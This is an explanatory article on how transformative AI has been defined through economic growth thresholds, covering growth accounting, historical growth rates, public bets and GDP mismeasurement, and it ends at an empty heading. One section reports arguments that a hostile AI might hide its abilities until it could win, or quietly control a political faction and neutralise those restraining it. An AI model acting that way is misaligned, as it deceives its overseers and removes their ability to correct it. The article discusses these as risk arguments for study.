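# Transformative AI defined by economic growth, and whether current AI is within historical trends

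## How economic growth is measured

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One common way to measure such a transition is by the growth rate of the economy. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quotes a definition under which AI is transformative if it drives the world economy to grow by roughly 20 to 30% a year, compared with about 3% now. Applying such a definition, or working out whether AI has changed growth at all, requires knowing what statisticians add up when they measure an economy and how growth compounds over time.

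### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. The guide *Gross Domestic Product* gives the example of a coat, which is counted, while its fabric, buttons and zippers are not, because the coat's price already includes them. If a mill sells $40 of cloth to a tailor, who sells the finished coat for $100, GDP rises by $100. Adding up each business's contribution, called value added, gives the same total, with $40 from the mill and $60 from the tailor. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* gives another way to calculate GDP, which is to add up spending: household consumption, private investment, government purchases and exports minus imports.

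Growth rates are meant to track the quantity of goods and services produced, so statisticians first adjust GDP for inflation to get "real" GDP. The adjustment is rough. In the textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth*, Bradford DeLong writes that many economists think official US figures understate real growth by about one percentage point a year, largely because new products are so hard to value. A rise in growth from 2% to 3% is a one-percentage-point increase, even though the rate itself is 50% higher.

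Gross world product (GWP) is GDP for the whole world. Davidson describes it as the number of people multiplied by their average income, so GWP can double because there are twice as many people or because people are twice as rich. Both numbers have risen historically, but for most of history nearly all growth came from population. Output per person, or GDP per capita, is GDP divided by population. When growth rates are low, the growth rate of total output is close to the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person. By DeLong's figures, world population grew by 0.6% a year in the 19th century and output per person by roughly 1%, so total output grew by about 1.6% a year. A growth rate is therefore ambiguous unless it is specified as total or per person.

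Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It matters for living standards because people can only work so many hours, so income per person cannot keep rising for long unless each hour yields more. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), calculates that if US labour productivity grew by 2.2% a year instead of 1.5%, GDP per person after a decade would be 7% higher than at the slower rate.

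According to *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, the official US productivity figures leave out general government, whose output statisticians estimate mainly from what its employees earn. A measure built that way shows little or no productivity growth, whatever the employees achieve. Leaving government out is one reason why official US output per hour grows slightly faster than US GDP per person.

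### Growth accounting

Output per hour can rise just because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) separates that effect from everything else: it is the output growth left over after counting growth in labour and capital. The method goes back to a 1957 article by the economist Robert Solow. It starts from a production function, Q = A × f(K, L), in which output Q depends on capital K (machines, buildings, software), on labour L, and on a technology term A that multiplies the whole. Differentiating with respect to time gives the growth-accounting identity:

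output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + TFP growth

The capital and labour shares are the fractions of total income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they sum to one. Economists use them to estimate how much output rises when capital or labour alone rises by 1%, which is harder to observe. The estimates are exact only if markets are perfectly competitive, so that each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, and if doubling both inputs would exactly double output. Real economies meet these conditions only approximately.

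The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) supplies real numbers to put in. In 2025 the output of US private businesses outside farming grew by 2.6%. Their capital grew by 2.7% and their labour by 1.1%, where "labour" takes in both hours worked and the changing skills of the workforce. The published totals imply a capital share of about 0.38, so the contribution of the inputs was:

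0.38 × 2.7 + 0.62 × 1.1 ≈ 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7

TFP growth is what remains, 2.6 − 1.7 = 0.9%. (The bureau's own figure is 0.8%; the difference is rounding.)

Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they infer it as a residual. That residual includes the effects of better technology, but also those of better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers and capital to more productive firms. Moses Abramovitz, an early researcher on the subject, called it a "measure of our ignorance", and *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) still uses notation based on that label.

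Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides of the identity shows that growth in labour productivity, or output per hour, equals TFP growth, plus the capital share times the growth of capital per hour, plus the labour share times the growth of workforce skills. The bureau puts these contributions at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points for 2025, when labour productivity grew 2.2%. The distinction between labour productivity and TFP matters for AI because much of what companies spend on it is investment. Computers, the buildings that house them and purchased software all count as capital. If this capital helps employees produce more, labour productivity rises, but TFP rises only by the part of the gain that the extra capital does not explain.

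Published estimates of TFP's contribution to growth are hard to compare because they treat capital differently. TFP growth causes some of the growth in capital, since a more productive economy has more output to invest. The standard identity counts that investment as part of capital's contribution. Jones sets out a version that counts it as part of TFP's, by tracking the ratio of capital to output instead of capital. When capital keeps pace with output, one point of TFP growth eventually raises output per hour by 1/(1 − capital share) points, or 1.5 points if the capital share is a third. On Jones's accounting, TFP contributed 2.0 of the 2.5 points of yearly growth in US output per hour between 1948 and 2013. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, using the standard method, attributes only 0.9 of 2.0 points to TFP between 1987 and 2025. The difference reflects both the periods and the treatment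 of capital, and converting the bureau's 0.9 to Jones's terms gives about 1.4. So a forecast that AI will add half a point to TFP growth may be equivalent to one that it will add three quarters of a point to labour productivity growth.

### Doubling times

Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on earlier ones. An economy that grows at a steady annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage approximates the doubling time, but at 30% this shortcut is noticeably inaccurate, giving 2.3 years instead of 2.6.

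| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Davidson uses the term "explosive growth" for the last row, in which the world economy grows by 30% a year, ten times the present rate. One year of 30% growth is slightly less than a decade of 3% growth, which compounds to 34%. As an example, Davidson cites the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States, which took from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

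### Level effects and growth effects

Any claim about AI's effect on growth needs a baseline, the growth expected without AI. AI-induced growth is actual growth minus that baseline, and it can arise in two different ways.

Suppose a new technology makes the economy 20% more productive, once, and businesses take ten years to put it to full use. Since 1.2 to the power of one tenth is about 1.018, the technology adds about 1.8 percentage points to growth in each of those years. With a baseline of 2%, the economy grows at a little under 4% a year for a decade, then returns to 2%. Economists call this a level effect, because the economy stays 20% larger than it would have been but does not keep growing faster. If businesses take twenty years instead, the technology adds about 0.9 points a year for twenty years.

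A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. If growth rises from 2% to 3% and stays there, the economy is 10% ahead of its baseline after ten years, 22% ahead after twenty and 63% ahead after fifty, and the gap keeps widening. For the first twenty years, though, annual growth would look almost the same as under the 20% gain spread over twenty years, because the growth effect adds one percentage point a year and the 20% gain adds 0.9. A few years of faster growth are therefore not enough to tell the two kinds of effect apart, which requires either a much longer record or some understanding of the mechanism.

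Davidson, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, treats the level effect as the normal case. A new technology typically raises output once, and growth then continues at its usual rate. On this view, long-run growth comes from a steady supply of new technologies, and the growth rate depends on how much effort the world puts into producing them.

### Automation and general-purpose technologies

Automation happens when a machine or computer program takes over a task that people used to do. Economists often treat production as a set of tasks, some done by labour and the rest by capital, so automating a task moves it from labour to capital. Lecture slides from the Hoover Institution (2025) outline a framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which new tasks for people appear while machines gradually take over old ones. The fraction of tasks that are automated can then stay constant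 even though automation continues.

It also matters which tasks machines take over. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish automating production from automating research and development. A robot on an assembly line lets capital (K) do the work of labour (L), which changes how the two combine in the production function. A system that does research acts on the technology term (A) and could change how fast it grows.

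A general-purpose technology spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Syverson gives the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer as examples, and considers AI a plausible addition. Syverson estimates that the productivity booms that followed earlier general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. If growth then returns to its earlier rate, the boom has a level effect, leaving productivity between 10% and about a third higher than it would otherwise have been.

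### Headline historical rates

World figures before the 19th century are reconstructions. Angus Maddison, an economic historian whose estimates many later studies use, writes in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* that before 1820 "the documentation is weaker and the element of conjecture bigger", and scholars still dispute the early numbers. In the table below, the rate for the years 1 to 1500 is derived from DeLong's population and income estimates, which imply that world output slightly more than tripled. The rates from 1500 to 1998 come from the OECD's *The World Economy*, the rate for recent decades comes from Davidson, and the US rate comes from Jones.

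| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 1–1500 | about 0.08% | about 900 years |
| World output | 1500–1820 | 0.3% | about 230 years |
| World output | 1820–1950 | 1.6% | about 44 years |
| World output | 1950–1998 | 3.9% | about 18 years |
| World output | recent decades | about 3% | about 23 years |
| US income per person | 1870–2007 | about 2% | about 35 years |

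Writers on AI, such as Davidson on Planned Obsolescence, often summarize world economic growth as under 0.1% a year in the distant past, about 1% around 1800 and about 3% now. This summary is roughly right if the dates are treated with care. Growth below 0.1% fits the centuries before 1500 but not the two centuries after. The 1% figure is about right for output per person in the 19th century, but total output rose faster because the population was also growing.

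The US row shows growth per person, so it excludes population growth. Jones's exact average for 1870 to 2007 is 2.03% a year, with 1.76% up to 1929 and 2.23% from then on. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) again puts US growth at roughly 2% a year over 150 years.

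## Definitions of transformative AI by growth rate

The threshold of 20 to 30% growth a year developed from a historical comparison that did not involve growth rates. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority for its grants, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, wanted a name for the kind of AI it had in mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) called it "transformative AI" and defined it, roughly, by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He approached the question as a funder judging importance. He asked which developments in history had mattered most, answered that farming and industry had permanently changed the nature of civilisation, and then asked whether AI could do something on that scale.

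### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky conceded that the comparison left a lot to individual judgment, and added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three tests:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists would need to do, without human help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of a transition on that scale.
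- AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at about the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes the main cause of a transition on that scale.

The jobs-and-wages test is the closest to economics, but an AI system could pass it without affecting growth. The test is about what AI can do, so a system could pass before any firm had bought it. Even in use, a system that costs as much as the person it replaces would save its owner very little. Output would rise only if the replaced workers did other useful work, or if firms ran many more copies of the system than there had been workers. Karnofsky still expected large effects, partly because he thought AI with such broad abilities would far surpass people in some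 fields and so probably meet one of the other tests too.

The tests for scientific work and for AI-centred technology both refer to a comparable transition, so applying them still requires judgment. Karnofsky said that neither definition strictly implied the other, though he thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the conceptual one.

He also meant the term to cover more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress enough to count as transformative, even if it could do little else.

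Open Philanthropy later wrote that most readers took the historical comparison too lightly, perhaps because business writers use "fourth industrial revolution" for something much smaller. To show the scale it meant, the organisation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the original Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the later "industrial revolutions" of the 19th and 20th centuries. By that standard, AI as important as electricity would not be transformative.

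### From a comparison to a tenfold acceleration

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, needed a more precise definition of transformative AI to forecast when it would arrive. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when a developer could afford the computation to train a "transformative model". The research group Epoch AI summarizes this as a single trained model whose many copies, taken together, would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra added that such a model would have to be fairly general-purpose but "not necessarily full blown AGI".

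To get a growth rate for transformative AI, Cotra estimated that gross world product grew about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration across the Industrial Revolution. She then multiplied the present rate of 2 to 3% by ten to get 20 to 30% a year.

Both steps are debatable. The factor of ten depends on the dates chosen and on shaky early data. The OECD's figures, 0.3% a year before 1820 and 1.6% after, imply that growth sped up only about fivefold. The same increase from a present rate of 3% would give a threshold of about 16%.

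The height of the threshold also depends on Cotra's choice to compare ratios of growth rates. In percentage points, growth rose by only about one point over the Industrial Revolution, on her figures or the OECD's, and the same rise today would take the world from 3% to 4%. The case for using ratios is that they track how fast the world changes relative to what people are used to. An economy doubles in about 700 years at 0.1% annual growth and in about 70 years at 1%, so a change that had taken many generations could now happen within one long life. Another tenfold acceleration would shorten the doubling time from a couple of decades to two to four years. Comparing ratios is a reasonable way to interpret "comparable to the Industrial Revolution", but other interpretations are possible.

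### What an AI system could cause and what adoption allows

Under Cotra's definition, world growth has to reach 20 to 30%, assuming people use the software everywhere it would be profitable.

The condition separates the growth a system could cause from the growth that slow adoption allows. Suppose an AI system could run most offices and laboratories at a fraction of their present cost, but hospitals have to wait for regulators to approve it, firms have years left on their old software contracts, and few managers know how to reorganise work around it. World growth might rise from 3% to 4% in the first few years. The system would still be transformative on Cotra's definition if growth would reach 20% or more once everyone who could profit from it was using it. Open Philanthropy similarly suggested that by 1810 the eventual effect of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed,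 although most of it had yet to happen. Little of that effect was visible in world growth up to then.

No statistical office can report whether an AI system meets this condition. Somebody has to model an economy in which adoption is complete, and the answer depends on what "profitable" means. For example, using AI systems to prescribe drugs isn't profitable if the law forbids it. One modeller might treat the law as temporary and another as permanent, and they could reach different conclusions about the same software. The condition also doesn't specify how long full adoption takes, which affects the annual growth rate. A system that eventually triples world output raises it by about 25% a year if the tripling takes five years, and by under 4% a year if it takes thirty.

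Cotra's own forecast hardly depends on the growth threshold. She estimated the computation a transformative model would need by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution. Epoch AI's summary suggests that she would have used the same comparisons under a somewhat different definition. The threshold became important when other researchers treated it as a claim about the economy.

### Explosive growth

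Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), began as a check on Cotra's, which gave transformative AI a probability of about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Those probabilities would be far too high if there were strong economic reasons to expect world growth of about 3% a year for the rest of the century. Davidson therefore defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, the top of Cotra's range, and asked whether it was plausible by 2100.

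Two other things changed. The definition of explosive growth doesn't mention AI, because it covers growth from any cause. Davidson, summarising Cotra's definition, also writes only that AI "drives" such growth, leaving out the condition that people use it wherever it pays. These changes shifted the question from what AI could do to how fast the economy will grow. Growth is much easier to check, but it can stay low for reasons unrelated to the abilities of AI systems.

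Davidson says he measures total world output instead of output per person because he was forecasting total output, and because its long record supplies the strongest argument that explosive growth could happen. In the series he uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Growth in output per person in the richest countries shows no sign of speeding up. The choice of measure therefore matters to the argument about whether explosive growth is likely, but it makes little difference to the threshold. World population grows by a little under 1% a year, so 30% growth in total output means roughly 29% per person.

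*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightened the definition by counting growth as explosive only when real gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Otherwise, a world economy that had collapsed could meet the 30% threshold just by recovering.

### A definition by productivity

Economists who adopted the term set a lower threshold. Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal (2025), in the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as AI that enables total factor productivity to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average for a sustained period.

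Comparing this with the other thresholds takes some conversion. Taking the Bureau of Labor Statistics' US average of 0.9% a year since 1987, three to five times the average is 2.7 to 4.5%. Consider an economy in which TFP grows by 4% a year:

- If capital earns a third of income, output per hour eventually grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP, or by 6% a year.
- Adding the 1.1% growth of labour in 2025 gives growth in total output of about 7% a year.

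Such an economy would double every ten years, and its output per person would grow about three times as fast as that of the United States since 1870. It is well within the range that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal call transformative, but its growth rate is only about a third of Cotra's lower bound and less than a quarter of Davidson's threshold. For total output to grow by 20% a year under the same assumptions, TFP would have to grow by nearly 13% a year, or 14 times its recent average.

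The gap remains even with Jones's higher historical average of 2.0 percentage points a year, which includes the investment that TFP growth causes. Five times that is 10%, half of Cotra's lower bound.

The assumption that capital earns a third of income matters much more. If AI systems took over so much work that capital earned 80% of income, each point of TFP growth would eventually add five points to growth in output per hour. TFP growth of 4% would then mean growth of 20%, and the same economy would pass both tests. With further automation, the order of the tests can reverse. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, point out that a standard textbook model produces a growth explosion once capital replaces labour, because the supply of workers no longer limits output. Most of the growth in such a model can come from adding machines, and growth accounting would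 attribute it to capital. World output could then grow explosively while TFP growth stayed below three times its average. The gap between the definitions therefore depends on whether AI mostly helps people work or mostly replaces them.

### The thresholds on one scale

Moll and Imas recommend translating growth rates into levels, because few people have an intuitive sense of what a growth rate implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. The table applies the same arithmetic to the definitions and to a bet Karnofsky made later. At its present growth rate of 3%, the world economy would be 1.6 times as large after 15 years.

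| Source | What grows | Period | Actual or potential | Growth of total output per year | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | World output | Not specified | Potential, with full adoption | 20–30% | 15–51 |
| Davidson | World output | Not specified | Actual | Over 30% | Over 51 |
| Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal | TFP | Sustained | Actual | About 5–8%, at US rates | 2–3 |
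| Karnofsky's bet | World output | 2024 to 2044 | Actual | 7.2% on average | 2.8 |

Karnofsky's bet is with the economist Bryan Caplan, who expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins if real gross world product in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. The lower limit covers catastrophes, which a threshold for fast growth would miss. Quadrupling in 20 years requires average growth of 7.2% a year, so the economy with 4% TFP growth would come very close to meeting that condition. Karnofsky proposed the bet as a way to capture things getting "extremely crazy" because of AI, though not as a replacement for his definition of transformative AI. The average growth needed to quadruple output is about a third of Cotra's lower bound.

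The period over which growth is measured also matters, because it determines whether a one-time rise in the level of output is enough. Suppose a new AI system raises productivity once, by 30%, and every firm in the world adopts it within a year. World output grows by over 30% that year, and then growth returns to 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition counts that as explosive growth, but Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's does not, because the faster productivity growth doesn't last. If firms took 20 years to adopt the system, which is more likely, no definition in the table would count the same gain.

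### The 15% wager

In August 2026, several people bet on a version of the definition that anyone can check. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, bet that US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet that it won't. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so the bet favours his side if the probability of such a year is above 20%.

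In a working paper for Anthropic's research institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) also use a figure of 15%. They model three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 and write of "transformative effects" only in the most extreme, where annual GDP growth reaches that rate. This is half of Davidson's threshold but would still double an economy in five years.

The wager is easier to win than a bet on Davidson's threshold for two other reasons. First, it covers only the United States, which produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If the US economy grew by a little over 15% while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world output would rise by only about 6%. Second, it requires only one year of fast growth, so a single jump in productivity could settle the bet even if growth then fell back to 2%. But the wager is stricter than Cotra's definition in one respect,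 because it counts only actual output. If by 2033 AI systems could raise growth to 30% but firms have been slow to adopt them, MacAskill's side loses.

The bet about AI uses output per person, and its terms count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. Otherwise, a large enough population of AI systems could hold down measured output per person during an enormous economic boom.

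The parties added the clause about the previous peak on 15 August, the day after Moll proposed the bet. It requires GDP per person in some quarter to be at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. If the bet had only compared each quarter with the same quarter of the previous year, a recovery from a recession could have met the threshold. Suppose GDP per person falls from 100 to 88 in a deep slump and recovers to 102 a year later. It has risen by 16% in a year but is only 2% higher than before the slump, and AI need not have contributed anything. The terms give the rebound after Covid as an example of what they exclude.

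The clause makes it harder for MacAskill's side to win, because after such a slump GDP per person would have to rise by 31%, from 88 to 115, for them to win within a year. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* reproduces an earlier bet on world output, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, that has a similar rule. Barnett wins if either real gross world product or the world's primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 2043.

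## What a growth-rate definition misses

Economic growth is a proxy for how much people's lives change, which is harder to measure. But AI could end or remake human life while output grew at its usual 3%, or output could rise fast without much else changing.

### Catastrophe at ordinary growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021), two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, debated in writing whether fast growth would come before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to remain at about 5% a year until, one day, "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". An AI system that killed everyone would matter more than the Industrial Revolution did, but in that scenario world output would never have grown by 30% in a year, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

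Yudkowsky expects growth to stay on trend partly because institutions slow down new technology. Scientists can already design a vaccine in about a day, he argues, and bureaucracy accounts for the rest of the wait, so an AI that did the design in an hour would save almost no time. He also thinks AI systems become useful when they cross thresholds of ability. AlphaFold 2, unlike its predecessor, predicted protein shapes well enough to start replacing other methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also describes his argument that a system with hostile aims would do best to appear weaker than it was until it could win, and would add less to output in the meantime.

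Even a less sudden catastrophe could come before the growth. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that it could come years before growth speeds up. One reason is that automating ordinary jobs takes systems that are cheaper than the workers, while a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction from behind the scenes. Another is that firms need time to design products, build factories and win customers from established competitors before the world economy speeds up. Taking power can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

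Kokotajlo also cites the precedent of European powers, which by 1700 ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. A commenter on the essay objected that things were already speeding up by 1700. The figures from DeLong and the OECD partly support this, since world output grew about four times as fast between 1500 and 1820 as it had over the previous 1,500 years. But the rate was only 0.3% a year, too low for anyone alive then to notice.

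Christiano expects more warning from economic growth. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes 19% annual growth, just below Cotra's lower bound. He argues that developers will be able to build a slightly weaker system before they can build an extremely powerful one, that the weaker system would already be very valuable, and that companies competing to sell useful AI won't leave large, easy improvements unmade. In a later conversation with Kokotajlo, he added that AI products may take far less time to develop than earlier products did, so they could spread through the economy before much better versions exist. Even so, according to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

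A definition shouldn't depend on who is right about this. Cotra's condition of full adoption removes part of the problem. If the system that killed everyone could also have run laboratories and factories cheaply, it was transformative before it killed anyone, whatever the growth rate. But Kokotajlo also imagines a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Few businesses would find it profitable, so even full adoption would do little for growth, yet the system might still be clever enough to neutralise the people trying to restrain it. Karnofsky's tests that don't involve growth would cover this case better. A takeover is also only one way AI could matter before it raises growth. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* suggests that the first large effects could be on science, on how people form beliefs or on who holds power.

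### The Industrial Revolution in its own time

The Industrial Revolution, on which Cotra based her threshold, would have been hard to recognise from growth figures at the time. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) estimates that steam added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, and that British total factor productivity grew by only 0.19% a year between 1801 and 1830. Steam contributed little because it was still a small part of the economy. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that in 1830 steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power, and that steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. An observer in 1830 looking for a tenfold acceleration would have concluded that nothing on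 the scale of the agricultural revolution was under way.

The usual reply is that a transition can become hard to stop before growth figures show it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, uses the term for the kind of impact Open Philanthropy thought AI might have within a few decades, with Britain around 1810 as the model. For the reply to make sense, something must already have changed by then that made later growth hard to stop. One candidate comes from Crafts (2021), who in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* locates the essence of the Industrial Revolution in the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than in a quick rise in productivity. On this view, an observer in 1810 should have studied how people were developing technology instead of how much they were producing. The same would apply now to AI, which an article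 published by the IMF (2025) also describes as a new method of invention.

Cotra's condition doesn't capture this kind of lock-in. Early steam engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power remained the better choice for many businesses. Even if everyone who could have profited from a steam engine in 1810 had bought one, British growth would have stayed low. Crafts reports that the high-pressure engines that later spread through industry needed less than half as much coal as Watt's for the same power. These engines did not become economical in textile mills until the 1840s. Saying that the transition was locked in by 1810 therefore means predicting that people would keep improving the technology.

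Such predictions can fail. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) notes that the Industrial Revolution differed from other "efflorescences", or bursts of growth, because its growth sustained itself. Someone living through one of those other bursts could have claimed just as confidently that a transition was inevitable. The distinction is sound as history, but applying it to the present takes the kind of judgment that a growth threshold was meant to avoid.

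### Value that GDP leaves out

GDP records what buyers pay. When a company offers a free chatbot, the answers add nothing to its sales, however useful they are. Similarly, if a cheap AI-designed pill replaces an expensive operation, patients may live longer while spending on their treatment falls.

Improvements in quality are harder to see, because falling prices can hide them. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 AI-written reports at $1 each. Over the next year, better chips and algorithms make a report of the same quality much cheaper to produce, and competition brings the price down to 6 cents. Customers now buy 40,000 reports, so revenue rises from $1,000 to $2,400. Statisticians calculate real output growth by dividing the revenue ratio, 2.4, by the price ratio, 0.06, which shows that output is 40 times as large. Without a price index for reports of constant quality, they would measure growth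 of 140% instead of 3,900%.

Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that something very close to this has happened across the US AI sector. They start from the electricity that data centres use for AI, work out how many hours of chip time it powers, and multiply by the rental price of each type of chip. By this estimate, spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They assume that half of the computing goes to inference, which means running finished models for users, and half to research and training.

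They then picture the AI sector as an island that trades with the human economy. The island sells AI services, invests in new models, and imports electricity and human labour. In 2025 it sold $164 billion of services and invested $110 billion in models. Subtracting $23 billion of imports gives an "AI GDP" of about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

In dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145% a year. To estimate real growth, Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. For a given level of benchmark performance, the lowest price per token (roughly a word fragment) fell by about 97% a year. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell by 94% a year. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by two thirds a year. With these adjustments, AI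 GDP grew by about 2,600% in both 2024 and 2025.

That number doesn't measure benefit. Valued at 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 would be $31 trillion, more than the US economy produced in 2023. One reason this figure is absurd, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026), is that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to a point and much less beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use overpowered models for simple tasks. Their price index also follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, so customers who stay with a more expensive one don't get the full price cut the index records.

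Other weaknesses affect the $250 billion figure more than the growth rate. The even split between inference and training rests on anecdotal evidence, the labour cost of AI services is a provisional guess, and AI companies' profit margins are largely unknown. Even if the price of a comparable answer had fallen by 80% a year instead of 94%, the real output of inference would have grown about twelvefold each year.

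Little of this appears in official GDP, partly because statisticians lack a good price index and partly because firms buy much of the AI sector's output as an input to something else. GDP doesn't count such inputs separately, just as it doesn't count the cloth in a coat, so they raise GDP only if the firms produce more or better final goods. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the measured quality gains had passed through to final goods. They present this as an upper bound.

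Even the bound depends on which year's prices are used to value AI output. AI GDP was about 0.15% of US GDP in 2023, so growth of 2,600%, valued at 2023 prices, adds roughly 4 points to national growth in 2024. Valued at the much lower prices of 2024, it adds only about 0.3 points. The official US method takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives about 2 points.

The actual gap is probably much smaller. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that mismeasurement of AI is yet large enough to change the headline figures materially. *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022* (Lichtenberg 2025) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate of that amount, most of which is missing from official data. Even the full $160 billion is less than 1% of US output, and an error of that size couldn't hide growth of 20 or 30%. Mismeasurement matters more for the lower threshold of Brynjolfsson,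 Korinek and Agrawal, because 4 missing points of productivity growth a year would meet it if they were real and lasted.

The gap could also narrow. Computers and the internet mostly helped people work, so human time and attention limited their economic effect, but AI may replace workers. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that once buyers compare the price of AI with a wage instead of with the price of last year's model, it may fall more slowly. Growth in the sector's capacity would then show up in GDP, perhaps abruptly. In a companion policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), they urge statistical agencies to publish separate accounts for AI before that happens.

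### Fast growth that changes little else

A growth test can also count growth that hardly matters. Irish GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property onto the books of their Irish subsidiaries, but life in Ireland changed far less. Transfers like this cancel out in world output, so they couldn't trigger Cotra's or Davidson's threshold, but they could distort a test that covers one country.

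AI could raise world GDP while households consumed little more than before. This could happen if AI companies spent most of their income on data centres and on training models for use by other AI companies, because all that investment would count towards GDP. Korinek and McKelvey allow for a future in which AI capability keeps growing without broadly shared benefits for people. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that extra income does little for people's wellbeing once their needs are met, and that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, said in a speech quoted by the newsletter Import AI that a society which "doubles GDP and doubles its extinction risk" has done worse than its national accounts suggest.

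These are good reasons not to treat growth as a goal, but a change can be transformative without being beneficial. If an economy kept growing by 30% a year and most of the new output were data centres and power stations, people would still almost certainly notice them. The environmental objection itself depends on the physical world changing a great deal.

### Levels of transformative change

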